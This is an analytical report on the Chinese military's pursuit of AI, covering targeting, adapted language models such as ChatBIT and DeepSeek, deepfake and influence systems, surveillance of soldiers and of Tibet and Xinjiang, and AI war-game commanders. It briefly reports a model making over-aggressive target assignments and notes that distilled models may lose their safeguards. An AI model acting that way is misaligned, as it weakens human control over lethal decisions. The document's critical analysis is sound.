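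Journalists have found other requests. In November 2024 the PLA invited bids for robot dogs that would scout together for threats and clear explosives. Reuters could not determine whether anyone supplied them, according to its article *DeepSeek Powers China's Military Drones, Robot Dogs*. Humanoid.guide's *China accelerates research into military humanoid robots* reports that Reuters also could not determine whether anyone fulfilled two 2025 requests for humanoid robot technology.

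A request can even be evidence that the PLA lacks something. In June 2026, for instance, it wanted training data for humanoid robots and had roughly $300,000 to spend on a system that would gather and annotate images, radar readings and records of movement. If the PLA already had a capable robot soldier, it would be less likely to need a new system for collecting such basic data.

### What the requests imply about who fires

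Most targeting requests concern finding, fixing and tracking targets. This is only weak evidence that the PLA wants software to find targets and people to attack them, because requests about selecting and engaging targets would be rare in this collection whatever the PLA intended. Software that chooses when to fire would usually be part of a weapon or its control system, and the collection contains no major weapons, no classified documents and, in this study, few autonomous vehicles.

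The PLA's interest in target-recognition software does not show that it plans to remove officers from firing decisions. An army that requires an officer to approve every shot still needs to find its targets, and better recognition software could help the officer avoid hitting a civilian ship such as a ferry.

Even if an officer approves every attack, errors in the first three steps can add up. Suppose a program gets each step right 95 percent of the time, and its errors are independent. It will get all three right only about 86 percent of the time, so roughly one in seven of the targets it presents to the officer will involve at least one mistake.

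The weapon's software could also affect which target is hit after the officer has approved the attack. If a missile arrives ten minutes after the last report on a destroyer traveling at 30 knots, the ship may have moved about nine kilometers. The missile has to search for it and may find a ferry nearby, so the software determines which ship is hit, even though the officer chose the destroyer. Homing weapons have worked this way for decades, and most people would not call all of them autonomous weapons. But the officer has less control over what is hit when the missile can search and choose more freely.

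CSET does not say whether it looked for requirements about human approval, so the fact that it reports none does not show that there were none. Many suppliers would not need to know the rule. A company building a program to recognize ships needs to know which sensors the program will use and how accurate it has to be, but not who will authorize a missile launch.

The contract study comes closer to a search, because its keywords for finding AI-related awards include three Chinese versions of "human in the loop". One of them, 人在回路上, literally means "human *on* the loop", but McFaul and colleagues translate all three the same way. They do not report how many notices contained any of these phrases. A count would be useful if someone also read each result, because engineers also use "human in the loop" for simulators with a person at the controls. The specifications for an operator's console would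 be even more useful, because they might show whether it has a button to approve an attack, one to cancel it, or neither.

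## Language models and translation in the Chinese military

A large language model is software that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word, and can answer questions, translate, summarize and write. It can write the report that an officer reads before ordering an attack. PLA researchers have been adapting such models for intelligence work for several years, and the first to attract wide attention abroad was ChatBIT.

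### ChatBIT

Six researchers described ChatBIT, a language model for military use, in a Chinese defense journal in 2024. They worked at two institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body, and at two civilian universities. They began with a version of Llama, a model that the American company Meta lets the public download. This version had 13 billion parameters, the numerical values a model learns in training. They then trained it further on 100,000 records of military dialogue. According to Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), a Reuters story, they wanted ChatBIT to gather and process intelligence and supply reliable information for operational decisions. They also planned to explore using it for strategic planning, simulation training and command.

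Vicuna-13B, a chatbot built on Meta's Llama, allegedly reached around 90 percent of the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4, according to *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024). The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta's open-source Llama model* wrongly attributed that figure to ChatBIT, another chatbot built on Llama. ChatBIT beat Vicuna in the researchers' own tests, but the 90 percent figure came from different tests.

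The researchers used two measures called BLEU and ROUGE, which count how many words and short phrases a model's answer shares with a reference answer. They measure similarity of wording, not accuracy. If the reference is "the brigade will not move before dawn" and the model writes "the brigade will move before dawn", all six of the model's words match but the meaning is reversed. In one of the researchers' individual examples, ChatBIT correctly described the work of the US Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna got it wrong, but a model fine-tuned on military dialogue should beat a general chatbot at military questions.

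Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, told Reuters that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens (fragments of words) that most models learn from. The comparison is a little unfair, because those trillions are used in original training, which Meta had already done, and fine-tuning needs far less. Still, Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT was capable of, and the researchers did not say in the paper whether any unit used it. According to Recorded Future (2025), an American threat-intelligence company, the researchers warned in their article that existing language models have a serious problem with hallucination (presenting invented information as fact). They called the models unsuitable for direct use on open-source intelligence, which analysts draw from public material such as news and social media.

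Meta's license forbids military use, and the company called any use by the PLA unauthorized. It also dismissed a "single, and outdated, version" of Llama as irrelevant. Meta had an obvious interest in saying so, but it was probably right about ChatBIT's capabilities. The paper matters more as evidence of intent and method. It showed that PLA institutes could adapt an American model and publish the results, and that Meta could do little to stop them.

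In similar work, a team at the state-owned Aviation Industry Corporation of China used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar while a second program adjusted the jamming moment by moment. Cheung reports that this raised the score in a simulation by 25 to 31 percent, but we cannot infer from that how well it would work against a real radar.

### The move to Chinese models

The PLA soon had good Chinese alternatives. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and PLA purchase notices began to name the company in February. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so anyone can download the parameters and run the models on their own computers. This suits a military because a unit can install a model on a network with no internet connection, so the developer never sees the unit's questions.

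In October 2025, Reuters published a survey of this shift based on hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. Reuters saw a dozen tenders from PLA entities that year that indicated the use of DeepSeek models, and one that referred to Alibaba's Qwen. It could not establish whether all the products in the documents had been built. It also could not verify every tender seen by the Jamestown Foundation, whose researchers had reviewed several hundred from a six-month period. DeepSeek, China's defense ministry, and the universities and firms behind the patents did not answer Reuters' questions.

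*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), the Jamestown study, found dozens of notices that asked for tools based on DeepSeek. Recorded Future counted more than 150 references to the company by late May 2025, though one document could contain several. These figures are very different from Reuters's but compatible with it, because Reuters counted the tenders it saw, the Jamestown study counted notices and Recorded Future counted mentions. All three are small beside the roughly 25,000 notices that the PLA's procurement platform posts every day. They are good evidence that many units wanted to try DeepSeek, but they do not show how many use it or for what.

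PLA researchers disagree about how useful DeepSeek is. Cheung and Lau found experts at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology who praised it for running on modest Chinese chips and for combining radar, satellite and drone data quickly. Others reported that its speed fluctuated, that its results were hard to reproduce on a disrupted network, and that the tests had used too few samples. Some of the researchers' articles also warned that "black-box" reasoning could erode human oversight and make it harder to hold anyone accountable for lethal operations.

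DeepSeek's lead over other Chinese models may not have lasted. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes the military purchasing records in the House committees' November 2026 report. In January 2026 the PLA sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" and required that developers be able to use either DeepSeek or Qwen on them. A May request for comments named those two, Moonshot AI's Kimi, and models from MiniMax. All four had to work on an internal military network, where the PLA wanted to use them to develop software and AI agents. In a July notice, the PLA sought DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records and assist with clinical decisions. A military that can swap one model for another depends less on any single company, and export controls or sanctions on DeepSeek alone would do little to slow it.

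The report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China has an annex on Zhipu, a Beijing company whose GLM models the PLA asked for in October 2024. People associated with a cyber intelligence unit visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. According to IANS, the committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and Zhipu, but did not say what the visitors discussed. The visitors may have been commissioning something secret or just getting help with software they had bought.

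### Learning from American models

PLA researchers still use American models. Some use them for distillation, in which they send many questions to a powerful model, collect its answers and train a smaller model to imitate them. The smaller model can then run on their own computers.

In July 2026 Reuters published a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on the subject, which AsiaOne carried as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation had analyzed over 60 of the papers, and Reuters checked the literature and added about two dozen cases. Cheung said the researchers wanted the American models' reasoning steps as well as their answers, because reasoning is much harder to teach.

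Researchers at Unit 96941, which does military intelligence and cyber warfare in Beijing, considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarize software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries and ran it entirely inside military networks. At the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to produce artificial examples for a program that sorts social media posts. Anthropic said it does not sell access to Claude in China, and that distilled models, which are trained on another model's output, may lose the original's safeguards.

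Both American models were small and old by the time Reuters wrote about them, so the two cases do not show that the PLA can copy the best current ones. Distillation also has uses unrelated to American companies. The National University of Defense Technology used it to shrink an image-processing model so that a drone could analyze video and support targeting decisions even after losing contact with its operator.

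### Nvidia and Huawei chips

Training a model requires powerful chips, and the United States has banned exports of Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China since September 2022. Reuters' 2025 review found 35 patent applications that mentioned A100s, filed over two years by academics at the National University of Defense Technology and at the "Seven Sons", a group of sanctioned universities that do defense research. The same institutions filed 15 that cited Huawei's Ascend chips, a Chinese substitute. In a patent application filed as late as June 2025, the Rocket Force University of Engineering said it had used A100s to train a system for detecting targets in satellite or aerial images.

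Reuters could not determine whether the institutions had bought the chips before the ban, because the patents do not show when the chips entered China. The patents are also weak evidence of what the PLA buys now, because a laboratory will mention whatever it already owns. Cheung told Reuters that the PLA was turning to contractors who claim to use only Chinese hardware. One of them, Shanxi 100 Trust, builds its servers mainly around Huawei processors and has won one of the largest PLA contracts for DeepSeek tools. Reuters could not confirm the overall trend, although the tenders it saw included demand for Huawei chips.

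Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo told Reuters that the company cannot track individual resales. He argued that "recycling small quantities of old, second-hand products" enables nothing new, that using restricted products for military purposes would be a "nonstarter" without support and maintenance, and that China has enough domestic chips anyway. The argument about support is the weakest. It may apply to a command center that has to work every day for years, but the Rocket Force university evidently managed to train a target detector. If Rizzo is right about domestic chips, export controls limit the PLA less than their supporters hope. Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao, who leads a research center at the National University of Defense Technology, told Reuters that the restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree".

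### From a foreign broadcast to a weekly report

Much of what the PLA wants from language software is office work that people used to do slowly. Suppose an American admiral gives a television interview about Taiwan. The software might process it like this:

1. A program downloads the video, along with news stories and social media posts about it.
2. Speech recognition turns the sound into English text, and other software reads the captions and the broadcaster's logo.
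3. A voice-recognition program compares the speaker with stored recordings and identifies the admiral.
4. A translation program turns the English text into Chinese.
5. A language model picks out each event the admiral mentioned, with its time and place, and adds it to a database.
6. The model combines the interview with hundreds of other items in a weekly report and answers analysts' questions about them.

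CSET found PLA requests for most of these steps in its collection of purchase notices. The PLA sought live translation of audio and video, recognition of key leaders' voices, and automatic weekly and monthly reports. For speech and video, it specified English most clearly. Another request was for rapid translation of Ukrainian texts, documents and images, presumably so that the PLA could study the war in Ukraine. The PLA also wanted AI to combine public or purchased texts on subjects such as policy changes, foreign laboratories' research, think tank reports and epidemics.

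People still do some of the translation. In April 2025 a buyer in the PLA or the defense industry asked for internet data collection with machine translation, question answering and report writing by a large model. According to Recorded Future, the same project included "text manual precise translation", so the buyer apparently did not want to rely on software for every document. A request in CSET's collection was for a tool to compare a video's own subtitles with an AI translation, which would be an easy way to find mistakes.

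In October 2024 a research institute of Norinco, a state-owned arms manufacturer, applied to patent a method of building a military language model from Zhipu's ChatGLM. The model would learn from public sources, spies' reports, intercepted signals, maps and satellite images, and technical data on weapons. Military specialists would check and supplement part of the training data. The finished model would work from prepared instructions for different jobs, including helping an analyst identify missing intelligence and helping a commander plan the next step when making decisions in real time. The same software would then collect information, interpret it and propose a response, and an error at the start could pass through every stage.

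Chinese authorities granted that patent in May 2025, but this does not mean that anyone has built the system. Better evidence of use comes from TRS, a Chinese data company that offers a large model for open-source intelligence. Its 2024 annual report suggests that the customers include "multiple defense departments" and two PLA universities. The company later said it had added DeepSeek's R1 to the model family that includes this one. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* warns that companies selling such software have good reason to exaggerate how well it works.

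Recorded Future found hundreds of likely references to generative AI in procurement records, but only three likely cases of the PLA or defense industry buying or seeking it for intelligence, and another 15 plausible ones. One of the three was a system to spot early signs of infectious disease. Another was a set of document-processing tools for a shipbuilding research institute that asked for an "OpenAI interface". Recorded Future infers that the institute probably wanted OpenAI's technology. That may be right, but many other companies' models accept requests in the same format, so the phrase could just describe how the programs should connect.

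### Deepfakes and cognitive domain operations

The same technology can also produce false material, which the PLA could use in its cognitive domain operations in peacetime and war. CSET found a request for an "intelligent deepfake system". Deepfakes are realistic fake images, videos or recordings made with AI. The system would collect public video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages and store them in a "fake sample library". Operators could search the library by keyword or by describing a person, object or action. They could put faces and heads from the library onto people in other videos, or create new scenes with sound.

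A library like this would save time in a crisis. An operator who wanted to fake a video of a Taiwanese general announcing a surrender would already have footage of the general's face and perhaps hours of speech. But people would still have to see the video and believe it.

In other requests dealing with that problem, the PLA asked for a language model to gather "cognitive domain information" from across the internet and analyze potential targets of influence. It also wanted one platform to map social circles online and simulate how a message would spread through them, and another to simulate social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving away secrets. An operator could use such tools to choose an audience, write a message for it and predict the response. CSET does not report whether any of the tools worked.

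Some of the equipment was for use inside China. One request was for portable deepfake systems for Tibet, and another was for such systems combined with translating loudspeakers, drones that make public announcements, and vehicle-mounted speakers. CSET suggests that the Tibetan systems could be used to manipulate local opinion. The PLA may have had narrower uses in mind, but it is hard to think of a harmless one.

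In April 2024, Norinco's research institute also applied to patent a way of using Sora, OpenAI's video generator, for cognitive warfare. OpenAI had announced Sora but did not release it to the public until that December, so the applicants had probably not been able to test the idea.

The PLA also worries about deepfakes. In one request, it asked for a system that could recognize fake people in images and videos and identify swapped faces and heads. The request specified four detection models and three sets of test data, presumably because each model would miss some fakes that another would catch. *PLA Daily* had warned in 2020 that foreign intelligence agencies could use deepfakes to interfere with their rivals' work. The PLA's own fakes could also interfere with its work. If one unit posts a false video on foreign social media, another unit's software may download it, translate it and include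 it in a report to headquarters.

### How an error reaches a commander

Suppose that during a war the PLA intercepts an English message from a relief organization, which says that a ferry terminal "is to be clear of civilians by noon". Chinese verbs do not change with tense, so a careless translation can easily present a plan as something that has already happened. The translation software writes that the terminal was clear at noon. A second program then condenses forty messages into one page and changes the sentence to "civilians have left the terminal". At one o'clock, a general who has been told that the enemy is unloading ammunition there approves a missile strike, while two hundred people are still inside because the ferry is late.

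The general had enough time and the authority to refuse, and no machine chose the target, so this was a human decision under every promise China has made about human control. But the general's information was inaccurate, and nothing on the page indicated this. A second report might not have exposed the error. If another office had summarized the same translation, the two reports would have agreed, and the general might reasonably have taken one as confirmation of the other.

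An invented fact could do the same damage. A model that has to fill in a heading called "civilians present" may write "none" when the forty messages don't mention civilians at all. This could be easier to catch than a mistranslation if the software linked every sentence to its source, because an officer would find no source for "none". To catch the mistranslation, someone who reads English would have to check the original.

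PLA researchers know about these dangers. Researchers at the Academy of Military Science warned in February 2024 that the limits of ChatGPT-like software could have catastrophic consequences if a military built it into command and control. Others at the academy had recommended in November 2023 that people and AI both contribute to intelligence work, and that developers make AI-generated content traceable and verifiable. These precautions are sensible, but they come from journal articles, and nobody outside the PLA knows whether its units have to follow them. Following them would also take up some of the time the software is supposed to save.

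Political pressure could introduce errors that checking a translation against the original would not catch. Recorded Future cites reports that China's intelligence services tend to assume the worst of foreign governments and shape their analysis to suit Party ideology. A model trained on such analysis would probably learn the same habits, and developers who want the PLA to adopt their models have a reason to keep them in line with Party ideology. Even with an accurate translation of the admiral's interview, the resulting report could still treat a routine remark about Taiwan as a threat. Researchers at a Chinese police university worry instead that ChatGPT would bring "Western capitalist values" into intelligence work.

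Some proposed uses would bring a language model much closer to the decision to attack. Chinese military researchers found that DeepSeek's V3 sometimes produced unstable or high-risk tactical suggestions, including what Cheung and Lau call "over-aggressive target assignments". An officer could reject a bad assignment only after noticing what was wrong with it, and the same model might have produced the intelligence report the officer would check it against.

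## AI surveillance of bases, soldiers and civilians

Besides software that translates and summarizes, the PLA has asked for software that monitors who enters a base, what soldiers do on their phones and, in some cases, what thousands of people post online. These requests come from the purchase notices that CSET studied. They are not for weapons, but finding, identifying and following someone are also the first three steps of an attack.

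### Cameras at the base gate

CSET found strikingly similar requirements in several of the requests. In the system they describe, a license plate reader and an underside scanner check each car arriving at a base, and the driver looks into a camera and puts a finger on a scanner before the gate opens. Some units also wanted signal jammers, or separate alarms for an intrusion, an attack and a hijacking. Most of the bases seemed to be in mainland China.

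One request was for more than 1,000 cameras, more than 250 drones and more than 130 pairs of smart translation glasses. Some of the cameras had to work in the dark, and others were "wearable pinhole" models. Guarding a perimeter doesn't require hidden, wearable cameras, so the buyer probably planned other uses as well. The glasses might be for dealing with foreigners, or with people in China who speak Uyghur or Tibetan, two of the languages the PLA specified in requests for translation systems.

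The PLA also wanted cameras that could detect a person or a small drone more than three kilometers away and a vehicle more than ten kilometers away. In other requests, it sought the ability to track at least 350 vehicles at once. No guard can watch that many, so the software would have to select which ones to show.

### How software recognizes a face or a walk

Face recognition software first finds the face in a picture, then rotates and resizes it so that the eyes are in a standard position. A neural network turns the adjusted image into a list of several hundred numbers. Engineers train the network on huge numbers of photographs so that it produces similar lists only for pictures of the same person. To identify someone, the software compares the new list with stored ones and reports a match when the similarity passes a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the software less likely to confuse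 strangers but more likely to miss people it should recognize.

The PLA has asked for facial recognition that can identify people wearing masks, which leave only the eyes and forehead visible. It also wanted up to 97 percent accuracy for faces turned 60 degrees, an angle that hides much of one side. Its requests include "liveness" detection, which looks for signs such as depth or small movements to stop people from opening a gate with a printed photograph.

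Gait recognition identifies people by how they walk. The software typically cuts the walker's outline out of each video frame and turns the sequence of outlines into numbers that reflect posture and stride. It can work when the camera is behind the person or too far away to see a face. But a heavy pack, different boots or a sore knee can change a person's walk, making them harder to match. The software also needs earlier video of that person walking in its database.

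ChinaFile's *Cameras and Software* describes police systems in which a user picks several pictures of the same person from a "snapshot library". The software then uses the time and place of each picture to draw the person's route on a map.

### What one error in ten million could mean

One PLA request was for enough storage for at least five million faces and five million vehicles. Another was for cameras with an "erroneous capture rate" of less than one in 10 million. Suppose this rate means false matches per comparison, so that when the software compares two strangers, it wrongly declares them the same person less than once in 10 million times. A search compares one new face with all five million stored faces:

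5,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 0.5

The system would then produce up to one false match for every two searches on average. If the errors are independent, up to about 39 percent of searches would return at least one wrong person. At 10,000 searches a day, the system could produce 5,000 false matches daily, even though its error rate looks negligible. With the same software, a base that stored only the faces of its 2,000 staff would get at most one false match in 5,000 searches.

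However, "capture" suggests a camera taking a picture, so the figure could instead be how often the camera saves a picture of something that isn't a face. The error rate and the storage requirement also come from different requests, and the PLA may never have planned to combine them.

A system with room for five million faces could also fill it with repeated pictures of far fewer people. If 5,000 people each pass four cameras a day and the system saves a picture every time, it will collect five million pictures in 250 days. The storage requirement alone is therefore weak evidence that the PLA keeps files on civilians.

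### Soldiers' phones and accounts

One unit wanted a "deep inspection" tool that could delete or recover information on phones, retrieve cloud data from apps the owner had uninstalled and automatically recognize "illegal" images. The tool would also look for signs of gambling in financial data from WeChat and Alipay, which people in China use for payments.

In another request, the PLA sought an AI tool to screen the online activity of thousands of people. The tool would scan their posts on WeChat, Weibo and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and check whether they gambled, played online games or used virtual private networks (VPNs), which can get around China's internet censorship. The PLA also wanted "scoring of and early warning about personnel", based on how many dangerous websites they had registered with and how dangerous the sites were. These included casino, lending and pornography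 sites, which could expose users to extortion.

Soldiers are the most likely targets, because a soldier with gambling debts is easier to bribe and an army can order its soldiers to hand over their phones. CSET suggests that the PLA may be looking for insider threats, but often could not tell whether the requests concerned PLA employees, Chinese civilians or others, such as foreign spies. The tool for scanning posts would be the easiest to use on outsiders, because it doesn't need access to anyone's phone.

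CSET's examples concern gambling and forbidden websites, not obedience in battle. But the purges already put pressure on officers not to refuse a doubtful strike, and software that scores their reliability could add to it.

### The police and the PLA in Tibet and Xinjiang

The requests connect the PLA to the police in a few places. Most concretely, one base's visitor registration terminals had to exchange information in real time with the Ministry of Public Security's mobile police network. A guard could use the link to check whether a visitor was wanted, and the police might learn who had visited the base.

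CSET also found requests for technology to use in Tibet and Xinjiang, including the deepfake systems for Tibet. Xinjiang, in the northwest, is home to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. CSET says there is evidence that the PLA supplies technology to police and local officials in regions such as Tibet, but it cites only one commentary. *Inside Tibet’s Digital Prison* (Mann, 2025) asserts that the military provides the technology while police and officials do the daily surveillance. A single commentary is weak support for such a broad claim. The PLA also has bases in both regions and guards the border with India, so a camera it orders for Tibet may not be for watching Tibetans.

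Three separate forces operate in these regions, and reports sometimes confuse them. The Ministry of Public Security runs the ordinary police. The People's Armed Police is a paramilitary force that patrols, staffs checkpoints and suppresses unrest. It is not part of the PLA, but since 2018 it has answered only to the Central Military Commission, which also commands the PLA. According to *Policing East Turkistan* (Carrdus 2023), an explainer for the Uyghur Human Rights Project, the PLA is not publicly known to have acted against civil unrest since the Tiananmen massacre of 1989. Some witnesses to unrest in Tibet in 2008 and Xinjiang in 2009 apparently mistook armed police for soldiers. The law still allows the PLA to help maintain public order.

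Procurement records also suggest that surveillance there is mainly police work. In *Monitoring the Frontier*, a study for the research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) found that police bureaus were the main buyers of surveillance equipment in Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, and that they were acquiring AI-enabled biometrics. "Main" does not mean a majority in Xinjiang, where police bureaus were the listed buyer in 55 of the 368 contracts that C4ADS flagged, according to *The Paper Trail of Repression* (Introvigne, 2026). The C4ADS study is poor evidence about the PLA, because the PLA has its own procurement platform.

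The best-documented system is Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Human Rights Watch's *China’s Algorithms of Repression* examined a 2017 version of the app that officials use to communicate with it. The platform gathers data from cameras, checkpoints, phones and home visits, and flags people for officials to investigate. The police run it, but the supplier was a subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group, which also wins many of the PLA's AI contracts. Sharing a supplier could spread methods from the police to the military, but it does not mean that the two share data or software.

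China says it needs this surveillance to fight crime and what it calls the "three forces" of separatism, terrorism and extremism. Xinjiang has suffered real attacks, including the 2014 bombing of a market in its capital, Urumqi. In 2019 the government said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists there since 2014. Human Rights Watch replies that Chinese law defines terrorism very broadly, and that most of what the platform looks for has no clear relationship to terrorism. The app treats using WhatsApp, avoiding one's neighbors and often not using the front door as suspicious. Using more electricity than normal can also prompt an investigation. The critics' argument is stronger, because a search for bombers would not need to treat so much ordinary behavior as a warning sign.

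Critics make a similar case about Tibet. *Weaponising Big Data*, by Turquoise Roof and Tibet Watch, describes a campaign there that criminalizes even moderate cultural and religious expression. In one Xinjiang county, 50 of the 70 new face recognition cameras listed in a procurement notice were for mosques, according to The China Project's *China’s invasive surveillance state is not yet a panopticon*.

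Studies differ on how well this equipment works together. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) analyzed about 76,000 procurement notices from across China and judged coordination "partial at best", while Namgyal's *Digital Surveillance in Tibet* (2026) describes a highly integrated system there. Both may be right, because the studies are six years apart and the authorities have put far more effort into surveillance in Tibet than in most of the country.

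Xinjiang also provides a rare example of what Chinese officials do when software gives them the names of people to act against. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang’s Muslims* (2020) describes a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. The platform had apparently flagged them, and officials then evaluated them and sent them to "political education". A human was formally in the loop, but official documents said that people "who ought to be taken, should be taken", the app scored officials on how they completed their tasks, and the authorities also detained officials they thought disloyal. It was therefore safer for officials to approve a detention than to refuse one. The list doesn't show how often they rejected the software's suggestions, because it contains only people they detained.

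### From recognizing a person to attacking one

Software built to recognize people at a gate lacks most of what a weapon needs. To find and kill a particular Taiwanese officer, a PLA drone would need much more than a stored photograph, which would be easy to supply. China has already published the names and identification numbers of nearly 20 Taiwanese officers it accused of spreading "separatist" propaganda, though CSET treats this as psychological pressure rather than preparation for strikes.

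The drone would then have to get a clear image of the officer's face, probably from above, at a distance and under a helmet. A camera that detects a person three kilometers away may record only a few pixels of the head, which is enough to show that someone is there but not to identify them.

A weapon would also need its target's precise location. A gate camera only has to show that someone is at the gate, while a missile needs a position that is accurate to within a few meters and updated as the person moves. CSET used this difference to classify unclear requests, counting those that required better data as targeting because guiding a weapon usually requires it.

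Finally, someone would have to connect the software to a weapon and decide when it may fire. A face match identifies the officer but does not show whether the officer is surrendering or standing beside a child. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) reported that exhibitors at a police equipment show in Beijing in June 2026 advertised cameras that they said could also measure a suspect's vital signs and "core motivation". It would be reckless to let a weapon rely on these sales claims.

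Adapting vehicle tracking would take much less work. An army usually attacks a truck because of its type, so the software doesn't need to identify the people inside. A system that follows 350 vehicles would need precise coordinates, a link to a weapon and training on military vehicles. Software that finds people without identifying them would also take much less work to adapt. The request in CSET's collection that comes closest to this kind of targeting is for recognizing camouflaged personnel, because it is explicitly about targets and does not involve names.

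CSET reports no request for a system that would pass a face or gait match to a weapon, but its collection lacks major weapons and classified documents, so it would be unlikely to contain one. Published research suggests that the military has not had to borrow technology from the police. CSET's *The Public AI Research Portfolio of China’s Security Forces* found that police organizations concentrated on subjects such as face and gait recognition, while military ones worked on tracking and targeting several objects at once. Another CSET study found that laboratories affiliated with the military were researching AI for target recognition and fire control, the aiming and firing of weapons. It noted that this work might be used in autonomous weapons, and that some PLA officers had serious reservations about such weapons. There is therefore evidence of research on targeting and firing, but not of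 a weapon that uses police-style identification.

If the PLA did build such a weapon and kept a human in the loop, the operator would probably see two photographs and a similarity score. People are bad at judging whether two photographs of unfamiliar faces show the same person. The task would be even harder because the software would already have discarded everyone who did not closely resemble the target.

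## The AI commander and other planning machines

Researchers at the PLA National Defense University's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang have given an AI supreme command of Chinese forces, but only in computer war games. Their experiment became public in 2024. Most planning software only suggests plans to an officer. Such software may matter more for human control than the AI commander does, because the PLA is much more likely to use it in a war.

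### The commander in the laboratory

Chen reports in the South China Morning Post article *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* that the AI had "unprecedented supreme command authority" in large war games involving all branches of the PLA. A team led by senior engineer Jia Chenxing modeled it on human commanders, including their experience, thought patterns, personality and flaws. The team confined it to the college's laboratory.

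*Virtual commander's operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation* (Jia, Ming and Ge, 2025) describes what is probably the same project. Staff can test a plan for a joint campaign by running it through a simulation many times, but in each run somebody has to play the commander and react to events. Existing simulations had no software that could do this intelligently, so they were hard to run without people. The virtual commander plays that role. According to Zira Daily, there were also not enough human commanders to take part in the games. The AI therefore seems to have been given supreme command in the simulations to make up for this shortage. Copying human flaws also makes sense for this purpose, because a plan that works only under a perfect commander would be no use to a real one.

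The design has a thinking model, a behavior model and a simulation model, all based on what the paper calls natural decision-making theory. This is presumably the field known in English as naturalistic decision-making, which studies how experienced people decide under pressure. A fire chief, for example, recognizes a fire as similar to an earlier one, thinks of a response that worked, imagines how it would go this time and acts if nothing seems wrong. The chief rarely compares a long list of options. A machine built this way would decide more like an experienced general than like a chess program that searches through millions of moves.

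The paper's abstract calls the design a "feasible solution" for simulations without people, but gives no win rates or comparisons with human officers. Chen writes that the AI was learning and growing fast, but this is hard to judge without such figures. Press accounts of papers from this journal also deserve some caution. In January 2024 Baidu's shares fell 11.5 percent in a day after the South China Morning Post used another paper from the journal to connect the company's AI with a PLA laboratory. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* disputes that connection.

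The college also uses planning software with human commanders. In June 2026, Science and Technology Daily described a drill in which the college's students faced a surprise attack. They used a decision-support system and a database of tactics to move quickly from reconnaissance reports to a command decision.

### Whether the PLA forbids AI command

Chen writes that China forbids AI to lead its armed forces, and cites the principle that "the Party commands the gun", under which only the Central Military Commission can mobilize the PLA. This principle bars any general or machine from taking command without the Party's authority, but it would not obviously stop the commission from delegating a task to software, as it already delegates tasks to theater commanders. *PLA Daily*'s insistence that commanders keep the final decision is better evidence of a norm against AI command. Chen's description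 of policy at the top is probably fair, but it rests on a political principle and an editorial line, not a published rule about AI.

Chen also applies the limit to headquarters. Humans remain in command there, while drones and robot dogs at the front are getting more freedom to move and "the power to fire". A ban limited to headquarters would not cover attacks by these machines.

### Ten thousand scenarios in 48 seconds

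In May 2025 a team led by Professor Fu Yanfang at Xi'an Technological University announced a system based on DeepSeek. Reuters reported the claim that the system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios, each with different terrain, forces and other variables, in 48 seconds, and that a conventional team of planners would need 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this.

Forty-eight hours is 172,800 seconds, so the claimed speedup is:

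172,800 / 48 = 3,600

The software would spend 4.8 milliseconds on each scenario and the planners about 17 seconds. That is barely enough time to read a description of a battle, so the human figure can't refer to careful work on 10,000 scenarios. GMT8 Press' *Military simulation major breakthrough!* (2025), which summarizes the university's announcement, instead says that a traditional commander takes 48 hours "to arrange", while AI can "reconstruct" 10,000 possibilities in 48 seconds. If the commander arranges only one scenario in that time, the speedup per scenario is 36 million. The comparison is a poor measurement because the speedup can change by a factor of 10,000 depending on how one reads a sentence.

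"Assess" may also be the wrong word. *Chinese Researchers Deploy DeepSeek AI to Simulate Military Scenarios* (2025) uses both "generate" and "simulate", and Global Times' *Chinese university unveils new DeepSeek-based simulated military scenario generator* (2025) calls the system a "generator". Generating a scenario means writing down who is where, with what weapons and in what weather. Simulating it means playing out the battle, and assessing it means judging what the result implies for a plan. Generation is by far the easiest. Four variables with ten values each give 10,000 combinations, which an ordinary program could list almost instantly. The team may have used DeepSeek to set up the variables and other software to combine them.

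None of these accounts mentions a test of the scenarios' quality, though one would not be hard to design. Experienced planners could grade a mixture of human and machine scenarios without knowing which were which. Researchers could also generate scenarios before an exercise and check whether any resembled what happened. The team left work on keeping humans in the loop for the future. At most, it has shown a fast way to produce material for war games, which would be useful for training but is far from choosing a good plan.

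### Other war-gaming systems

CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026) describes a system for battalion headquarters, developed by a team at the National University of Defense Technology, that sifts incoming reports, points out dangers and identifies missing information. The researchers tested it in a simulated beach landing against five military experts with an average of 12 years' service. It recalled vital data with more than 90 percent accuracy despite jamming, and the command team acted 43 percent faster than before.

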